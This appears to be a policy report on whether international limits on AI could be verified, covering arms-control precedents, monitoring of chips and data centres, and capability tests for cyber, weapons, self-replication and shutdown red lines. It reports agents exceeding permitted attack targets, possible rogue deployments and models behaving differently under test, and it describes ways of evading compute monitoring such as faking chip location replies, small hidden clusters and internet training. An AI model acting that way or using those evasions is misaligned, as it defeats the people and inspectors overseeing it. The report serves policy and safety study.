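But military value cannot fully explain why armies have held back from using gas. Gas is useful in battle even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth attribute armies' restraint partly to a taboo on poison that dates back to antiquity and has little logic behind it. For example, soldiers may not use tear gas as a weapon in war, even though police may use it on rioters.

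Stigma can lead governments to adopt a ban, as it did for landmines, but it is less dependable at keeping them committed to it once they have joined. The taboo on germ weapons gave the Soviet Union a good reason to hide them but did not make it give them up. The five European states had accepted the case against landmines for years before they decided they needed the weapons.

Fear of retaliation explains more about who breaks a ban and when than verification does. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol on the condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Nazi Germany used gas extensively, but never against a power that could respond in kind. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, which had none, and Iraq used it against Iran, which could do little to retaliate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report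 on how AI developers could support their claims with evidence, also concludes that states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control. A state that builds a prohibited weapon can expect others to do the same.

A state can retaliate against a breach only if it finds out about it. For that reason, Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way to observe compliance, though not necessarily a formal system. Comparing bans "with" and "without" verification hides differences in how easily breaches can be observed. The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention both lack inspectors, but a breach of the first is usually obvious, since soldiers know when they have been gassed. A breach of the second can stay hidden for decades, as it did in Soviet laboratories.

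The labels can also mislead when a treaty without verification rules overlaps with one that has them. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on deployed nuclear warheads had no verification rules of its own, but for most of the time it was in force, inspectors were still visiting both countries' missile bases under the 1991 START treaty.

### The selection problem

States insist on inspectors for the weapons they value most and most fear in a rival's hands, which are also the hardest to limit for long. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones in all other fields combined: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

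This can make verification look useless even when it helps. Suppose a ban on a weapon few states want has a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, with or without inspectors. A ban on a weapon they want badly has a 20% chance without inspectors and a 50% chance with them. If states verify only the second kind of ban, and won't sign it without inspectors, then 50% of the verified bans will last, compared with 90% of the unverified ones. An observer might conclude that inspectors make bans less likely to last, even though they raise the second kind's chance from 20% to 50%.

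The comparison also leaves out bans that states never signed. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, and their later talks on anti-satellite weapons also failed. If they had signed these bans without verification, one or both might have collapsed quickly, making unverified bans as a group look less durable.

Another bias in this comparison favours verification. Rivals usually admit each other's inspectors when relations are already improving, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987, and better relations would help any treaty survive. The end of the Cold War therefore explains some of the INF Treaty's early success.

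How long a treaty stays in force is a poor measure. Many nuclear agreements come with an end date, while most humanitarian bans have none. New START, for example, expired at the latest date its text allowed rather than collapsing. An unverified treaty can also survive because nobody can prove that a member is breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force through about 17 years of Soviet cheating, whereas the INF Treaty broke down five years after the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation. Better monitoring could shorten a treaty's life by exposing breaches that would otherwise stay hidden.

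### How much verification explains

The most informative comparisons involve the same weapon and the same rivals. They suggest that verification matters a good deal to whether states adopt a ban. In 1963 the superpowers banned the tests they could detect from a distance and exempted those that required inspections. The 1974 limit on underground tests took effect only after the two sides had improved their means of checking it. Politics and military interest favored the same outcome in both cases, so verification is probably only part of the explanation.

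Verification explains much less about which treaties stay in force. Of the endings described here, only the INF Treaty's centred on an accusation of cheating. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted missile defences. New START ended amid disagreements about China, Ukraine and shorter-range weapons, and the five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty because of a threat from a non-member. In each of these three cases, a government's interests had changed or the treaty no longer seemed to serve them.

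How much verification improves compliance depends on the weapon. Inspectors would add little to the ban on blinding lasers, which armies have scarcely any reason to break, or to the ban on using gas, since victims can report an attack. They matter most when a weapon is valuable and easy to hide. Of the two treaties that grew out of the old taboo on poison, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Members have cheated on both, but no known violation of the chemical treaty comes close in scale to the Soviet germ programme, which broke the biological one. The comparison is imperfect because the chemical treaty took effect after the Cold War, when the pressure to cheat was lower.

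There are too few cases, with too many overlapping causes, to say how much of the pattern verification explains. Verification probably matters less overall than military value and the fear of retaliation, although retaliation itself depends on being able to see what a rival is doing. But none of the unverified bans considered here has reliably restrained a weapon that a major power badly wanted and could build in secret. If an AI system met those two conditions, an unverified ban on it would have no successful precedent among these cases.

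## Could limits on AI training and computing power be monitored?

A state's ability to build an advanced AI system in secret depends largely on whether it can hide the computers. With the tools available in 2026, outsiders could probably find the largest training sites, and inspectors with enough access could learn most of what happens inside them. Small clusters of chips are much harder to find, and each year developers can do more with them.

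### Why training leaves traces

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. It can be counted in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding two numbers. A FLOP count is the total number of operations performed, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, gives two reasons for monitoring compute. First, the most advanced models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount that developers use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, compute is physical, which makes it harder to hide than data or algorithms. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers usually put thousands of them together, with a large power supply and cooling equipment.

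An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in training they perhaps reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts. That is about an eighth of the power of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, as described in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

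Existing and proposed limits vary widely. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of an existing model. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took at least four times as much compute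 as the treaty would allow for a new training run.

The table applies the same arithmetic to each limit. The last row comes from two other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares with the MIRI draft.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 5 kilowatts | MIRI draft: monitoring begins |
| 10^23 | 32 | 45 kilowatts | MIRI draft: post-training ban |
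| 10^24 | 320 | 450 kilowatts | MIRI draft: training ban |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | The example above |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Training ban in two other proposals |

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but need almost five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% use and lower-precision arithmetic that runs about twice as fast. On either estimate, breaking the training ban with an undeclared cluster would be slow. The post-training ban would be much easier to break, since 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months on the first set of assumptions and 73 days on the second.

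### Finding the chips

Chip supply records are the most promising way to track new hardware because so few companies make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at those companies could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's own chip industry complicates this, but Scher and colleagues still think monitoring production is feasible.

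Some of this could start soon, since manufacturers already keep production and sales records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that would help enforce export controls and could later support a treaty. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer as new. Production and sales records would show roughly how much computing power each buyer has, which is sensitive when the buyer is an army or an intelligence agency.

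Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange coded messages with servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method might reveal only a general location, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key inside the chip could fake its replies.

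Chips already sold are harder to trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of them, though that search covered only large sites. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

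Satellites can find some hidden sites without anyone's permission, but they reveal little about the work inside. The main sign of a site is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one small test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

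Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a small data centre uses no more than many ordinary businesses. A foreign inspector would also need help from the local power company, whose records could show when a site was busiest.

Satellites could easily detect a single site that carried out a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Stretching the run to about 290 days would reduce the site to 10,000 chips, near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. The MIRI draft's training ban covers runs that need only about 320 chips, a thirtieth of that size. These comparisons assume that nobody is hiding the site. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although it considers the upper end difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on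 AI* therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, and Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out how they are being used. A treaty would probably start with declarations, which need no new technology. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

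The draft would require much more disclosure for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, an amount of computation that three chips could complete in 90 days. Developers would have to show their code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, but they would see much of what a company most wants to keep from its competitors.

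One way to check a data centre's declaration is compute accounting, which compares the work it reports with the work its chips could have done. For example, 50,000 H100s provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million. If inspectors confirm that permitted jobs took 60 million, only 48 million remain, which is too few for the run. But the 69 million figure assumes that chips work at 40% of their top speed. If the operator could raise that to 60%, the run would need only 46 million chip-hours and would fit within the remaining 48 million. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently a cheating operator could use its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem.

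Inspectors could check the permitted jobs by rerunning parts of them and comparing the results. They would need computers that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could immediately begin counting chips, installing cameras and checking that no hardware leaves the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such physical inspections as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level adds hardware tests and continuous monitoring to catch active deception. The scale's creators judged its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

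AI Frontiers proposes making up for the missing technology by giving inspectors much broader access. They could read a company's internal messages, work logs, code and computing records, and use AI to search them for suspicious activity. AI Frontiers answers the objection that this would expose trade secrets by arguing that staff turnover, spying and hacking already spread them between companies and countries. AI companies probably are bad at keeping secrets, but a rival still learns less from stealing some files than from being able to read everything. Inspectors at one company also wouldn't see a government project run elsewhere, so the proposal still relies on tracking chips.

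*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, designed for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Each layer should provide largely independent evidence. Three of them are technical. First, security features inside a chip could keep a log of what the chip does. This could leave the least room for error, but a Chinese inspector might have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and insecure chips might need replacing. Second, network taps would intercept the data that chips send one another and compare it with the declared work. Third, sensors would measure physical quantities such as electricity use, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Some versions of the taps and sensors could be added to existing data centres.

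A network tap could expose parts of the model, so the model's owner would want a secure device to analyse the traffic and report only whether it matched the declaration. Using slower cables would expose much less, because inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code. With today's methods, chips usually need to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of 128 chips fast connections within the group but slow ones to the outside, so that each group could serve users but would be of little use in a large training run.

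None of the technical layers is ready for use between rivals. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, in less than two years. Nearly two years later, Barnett wrote in *The Closing Window* (2026) that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. Harack and colleagues outlined a scheme for such checks that would need specialised monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

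Several groups are working on the missing parts:

- The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs declared work, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The record would be evidence of what the chips did, but someone else would have to judge whether the work was allowed.
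- *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) outlines equipment that rivals could quickly add to existing data centres. It also asks other researchers whether they agree with its objectives and its account of the threats, a sign of how young the field is.
- The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how the parties to a check can inspect its code first, as Lawfare reports. All three were willing partners, so the demonstration does not show that the method would survive an attack by a hostile state.

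### Asking the people involved

The other three of the six layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These layers need little new technology, so states could use them long before the devices are ready.

Whistleblowers are most useful when a secret project needs many people. If each person who knew of a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, and they decided independently, a project with 200 such people would have an 87% chance of being reported within a year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening them with prison.

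Interviews could reveal contradictions between employees' accounts. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, and the researchers' own governments could supervise the interviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so governments could notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But these people also know a lot that has nothing to do with whether their employer broke a rule, and interviewers might ask about it.

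Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent. They might learn of a hidden data centre from intercepted messages or a human source. But other countries would find such evidence hard to check.

All three layers would become less useful if AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would know about a secret project. Barnett similarly argues that limits on research would be much less effective if they covered only human researchers.

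### How quickly would a compute limit go out of date?

A compute limit is only a proxy for a limit on what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing a finished model raises separate problems.

Better algorithms quickly make compute a weaker proxy for ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a third to a sixtieth. At the slower rate, the number of chips needed for a model would fall from 32,000 to 10,000, roughly the limit of what satellites can detect, in about 13 months. At the faster rate, this would take less than four months.

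The allowance of 16 undeclared chips would also become more dangerous. Those chips now need nearly five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but after three years of progress at the slower rate, they could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. Progress can be sudden, too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

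A treaty could lower its limits to keep up. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. By comparison, adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules took 27 months. But a lower limit covers smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

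The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the compute limit would not last without such a ban. This weakens the case for compute as a checkable limit, because a limit that inspectors can check fairly well would depend on research restrictions that they can hardly check at all. A new algorithm may begin as an idea and a few small experiments, which leave much less evidence than a data centre.

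Developers can also spread training over several sites. When large companies do this, the sites may still be easy to find. Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would use more than 800 megawatts each on average. However, inspectors would have to work out that the sites were training the same model.

Training over the ordinary internet, on many small groups of computers, is harder to monitor. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the developers using this method could gather enough chips this decade. Spreading the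 work also makes training less efficient.

That is reassuring for a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but not for the MIRI draft's limits. The largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to require monitoring under the draft. At their recent growth rate, they would exceed the draft's 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban within a year. The draft would make such runs illegal without approval and restrict research into better ways to distribute training. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but notes that a competent adversary might avoid detection.

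Compute limits also usually ignore inference, the running of a model after training. A developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it work on a problem for longer. *Beyond Training* reviews the rules with training thresholds and finds that none places any requirements on inference. A model trained below the limit could therefore still become dangerous if its owner runs it on a great many chips. Barnett points out that inference on that scale might happen only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

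Even then, slower cables might not keep training and inference apart. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt problems and then training them on the best attempts. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so chips that could do little except run a model could still do much of the computation needed to improve it. In one internet project that Epoch AI describes, producing the attempts used four times as much compute as the training itself.

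Monitoring becomes even harder if someone trains a dangerous model despite the limit, so compute limits are much better at preventing such a model than at containing it. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. A government also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

Chips already sold limit what a new treaty could do. Smuggled chips may have no reliable records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors count chips at military sites. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might also stockpile chips before it takes effect. He recommends tracking chips now, before governments decide whether to restrict AI, because it would cost relatively little and nobody knows when it will be too late to start.

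If governments tracked all new chips, the number of untracked ones would shrink, since AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. But better algorithms would make the remaining untracked chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then two years from now one untracked chip could do what takes nine today.

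## Could bans on dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour be monitored?

Behavioural red lines ban dangerous abilities directly, instead of limiting the computing power behind them, so an inspector has to examine the AI system itself. Outsiders can do this quite well when a developer gives them its model with the safeguards switched off, but they can do very little about a model they don't know exists.

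### How capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Testers turn a concern into specific tasks, give the system tools and a budget, let it attempt each task several times and record how often it succeeds. To test hacking, for example, they might build a mock company network and tell the system to break in. They usually want a version of the system without safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the system could have done the task.

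An inspector would need to know how a model behaves as well as what it can do. A model may contain the information needed to make a nerve agent but refuse to give it, so testers also try to get round its safeguards. Another may be able to exceed its instructions but rarely do so, which testers can learn only by watching how it handles difficult or impossible tasks.

Developers and governments already run tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its latest models, reports separate assessments of biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems, and its work covers hacking, chemistry and biology.

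The table applies this to four of the campaign's behavioural red lines.

| Red line | What an inspector would measure | Access required | Would a breach show before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Whether an agent can break into well-defended networks alone, and who will be able to obtain it | The model without safeguards, and the release plan | Yes, if testing comes before release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | How much the model improves a novice's chances, and whether its safeguards hold | The model with and without safeguards | Often, if testing comes before release |
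| Self-replication | Whether an agent can copy itself elsewhere and keep running, and how far AI speeds up AI research | Unreleased models, security arrangements and research records | Perhaps, since the ability should appear before an escape |
| Termination | Whether operators can stop every copy, and whether the system resists | Data centre controls and a shutdown drill | Only in part |

### Agents that carry out cyberattacks

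The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would ban the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Its examples include agents that carry out an entire attack on a hardened target on their own, and agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

Outsiders can measure abilities close to these. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

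AISI tested three OpenAI models on the network with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically taking about 15 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but needed about 43 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its networks before.

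Luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would do this less than one time in twenty. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also used a company network, so the result may not apply to a power grid.

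The result still supported a judgement about a threshold. OpenAI says its highest cyber rating, "Critical", covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said its results supported it for both Astra models.

A treaty body with AISI's access could also have raised the alarm before release, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. The campaign cites OpenAI's safety policy as an early example of a working red line because, under it, the company will halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, reaching the threshold led to precautions rather than a prohibition, and OpenAI launched the model with safeguards in place.

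Access of this kind also depends on the developer. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the American government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. AISI expects to test other companies' leading models, but its Zero Energy results so far concern only OpenAI.

An inspector would also have to check how the developer releases the agent. The clearest case of uncontrolled release is publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. Outsiders would notice the release immediately, but by then the developer could no longer monitor users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that refusals offered little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally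 declined a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

The same study found that the best open-weight models had the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027, although AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the big advances of 2026. The leading open model in the study, GLM-5.2, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The campaign does not define "uncontrolled", so a signatory can support the ban and still publish its models.

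### Help with weapons of mass destruction

Measuring how much a model helps someone to build a weapon is harder, because testers cannot ask volunteers to build one. They can instead run a trial with a harmless laboratory task. If 30 out of 100 novices completed it with the model's help and 10 out of 100 without, the model would have tripled a novice's chances of success. States would then have to agree how large an improvement counts as "facilitating" a weapon, and whether success at the harmless task is good evidence of success at the dangerous one. Written questions are quicker and cheaper, but they test whether a model can answer correctly, not whether a beginner could use the answers.

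Inspectors would need the model without safeguards to measure how well it can help someone make pathogens, and the normal version to test whether the safeguards work. They would also have to keep their questions secret, since detailed questions about making pathogens could help an attacker.

Tests of safeguards can miss rare failures. If inspectors make 3,000 varied attempts to get weapons advice and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. But if users made a million such attempts, as many as 1,000 could still work. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* adds that attackers search deliberately for weaknesses, so error rates from ordinary testing are not enough. It calls for systems to behave safely for essentially every input.

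Inspectors could prevent harm if they found a serious weakness in a model before its release. After release, someone seeking help with a weapon may look much like a student or a vaccine researcher, and only the company running the model would have records of its use.

### Systems that copy or improve themselves

Inspectors could test for self-replication by putting an agent in a sealed environment and checking whether it can obtain computing power, copy its own files to another machine, start the copy and keep it running after someone shuts down the original. But system administrators routinely do many of these steps, so a ban on every agent capable of them might cover a large share of commercial coding assistants. The danger also depends partly on the agent's surroundings, such as whether it can reach its own files and whether anyone would notice if it did, so inspectors would have to examine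 the company as well as the model.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to doing this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures, and it expected their chances to improve substantially within months. A rogue deployment might stay on the company's own computers, so this is not quite a test of self-replication.

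The campaign's ban also covers systems that significantly improve themselves, for which the evidence consists mostly of company records. METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic in October 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

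That review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. Even with extensive private data and the company's cooperation, the reviewers could conclude only that a breach of the threshold was plausible. If development is moving twice as fast as before, a four-month delay covers progress that used to take eight months.

### Systems that nobody can shut down

The termination red line prohibits systems that people cannot immediately stop after losing meaningful control. An inspector could watch a drill in which operators shut down every copy of a model, and compare the number of copies that stopped with the number in the company's records. This would require access to the controls of every data centre that runs the model, including those of outside cloud companies.

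A shutdown drill shows that operators can stop a system that does not resist. Finding out whether a system would resist requires testing its behaviour, and the available tests are narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that the company designed after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test does not directly measure resistance to shutdown, and good behaviour in one kind of situation may not carry over to others.

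Read literally, the ban could also apply to any powerful open-weight model, because its developer cannot stop the copies on other people's computers. Inspectors could tell this without running a test. States would have to decide whether they meant to prohibit such models.

### What disclosure costs

A company that invites inspectors in may still want to hide much of what they find. In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

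Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing how one laboratory speeds up its research might help every other laboratory do the same, which a ban on self-improving systems is supposed to prevent. But readers then have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing all the evidence. An American regulator might accept that. The Chinese government would be much less likely to accept an American organisation's summary of secret evidence from an American company, and the American government would be equally suspicious if the roles were reversed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival would have good reason to insist on seeing it.

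Even the terms of the inspectors' access can weaken the results. In the pilot early in 2026, any of the four companies could withdraw without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. Still, the companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's concessions helped it get far more access than outsiders usually have, but a treaty could not allow a party to leave an inspection in secret.

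Technology could make some disclosures less risky. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In general, the developer in a double-blind evaluation does not see the test questions, the tester does not see the model's inner workings, and both learn the score. This would suit a test of weapons knowledge, where each side has something dangerous or valuable to protect. It would help much less with the evidence that METR needed about Anthropic, because someone has to read and interpret research records.

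### Why a test cannot prove absence

A successful attack proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers made too few attempts or used the wrong method. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, in 3 out of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures.

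More attempts would solve that problem at a modest cost. They would not help if the model failed because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, and someone else later found better ones. Models may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI acknowledged some of this uncertainty before it released GPT-6 Astra, by saying that its preliminary results meant it could not rule out the Critical level.

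A treaty would therefore have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If inspectors must prove that a system crosses a line, any gap in the tests will favour developers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would put the burden on developers, just as nuclear regulators require a power company to show that an accident is extremely unlikely before operating a reactor. According to the post, the developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and because a better understanding would probably show that they do cross the lines.

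The post accepts that developers would therefore have to design different kinds of systems, but governments may not accept this. A strict burden of proof could prohibit most of the leading models now in use, and the countries that make them would have the most to lose. A weaker burden would allow systems that nobody has shown to be safe.

Whichever rule states chose, inspectors could apply it only to models they knew about. METR relied on the four companies to provide their most capable internal models. A company or government could submit a weaker model and withhold its best one, and no test of the weaker model would reveal this. Inspectors would have to look for signs of the missing model through compute accounting or staff interviews. Bans on capabilities thus depend on monitoring chips and data centres, which has gaps of its own.

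### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments have some experience of testing AI systems together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a trial on one model. SG AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial as a proof of concept. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran its cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

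The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The campaign thinks the network is well placed to help a future verification body.

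Shared methods would help, because results can depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest network in every completed run. The security company Irregular used different challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so even the order of difficulty was unreliable. If a treaty banned agents that could defeat "hardened" targets, one party could cite AISI's result as proof of a breach, and another could dispute it by citing the unsolved elite challenges.

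But the network's exercises have aimed to improve the tests, and no member has used one to check whether another was keeping a promise. AISI notes that members also have not settled how to evaluate a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, as opposed to the model inside it. China is not a member, so the network has no experience of testing between the United States and China. The members are not neutral either, and NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, said that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

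### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

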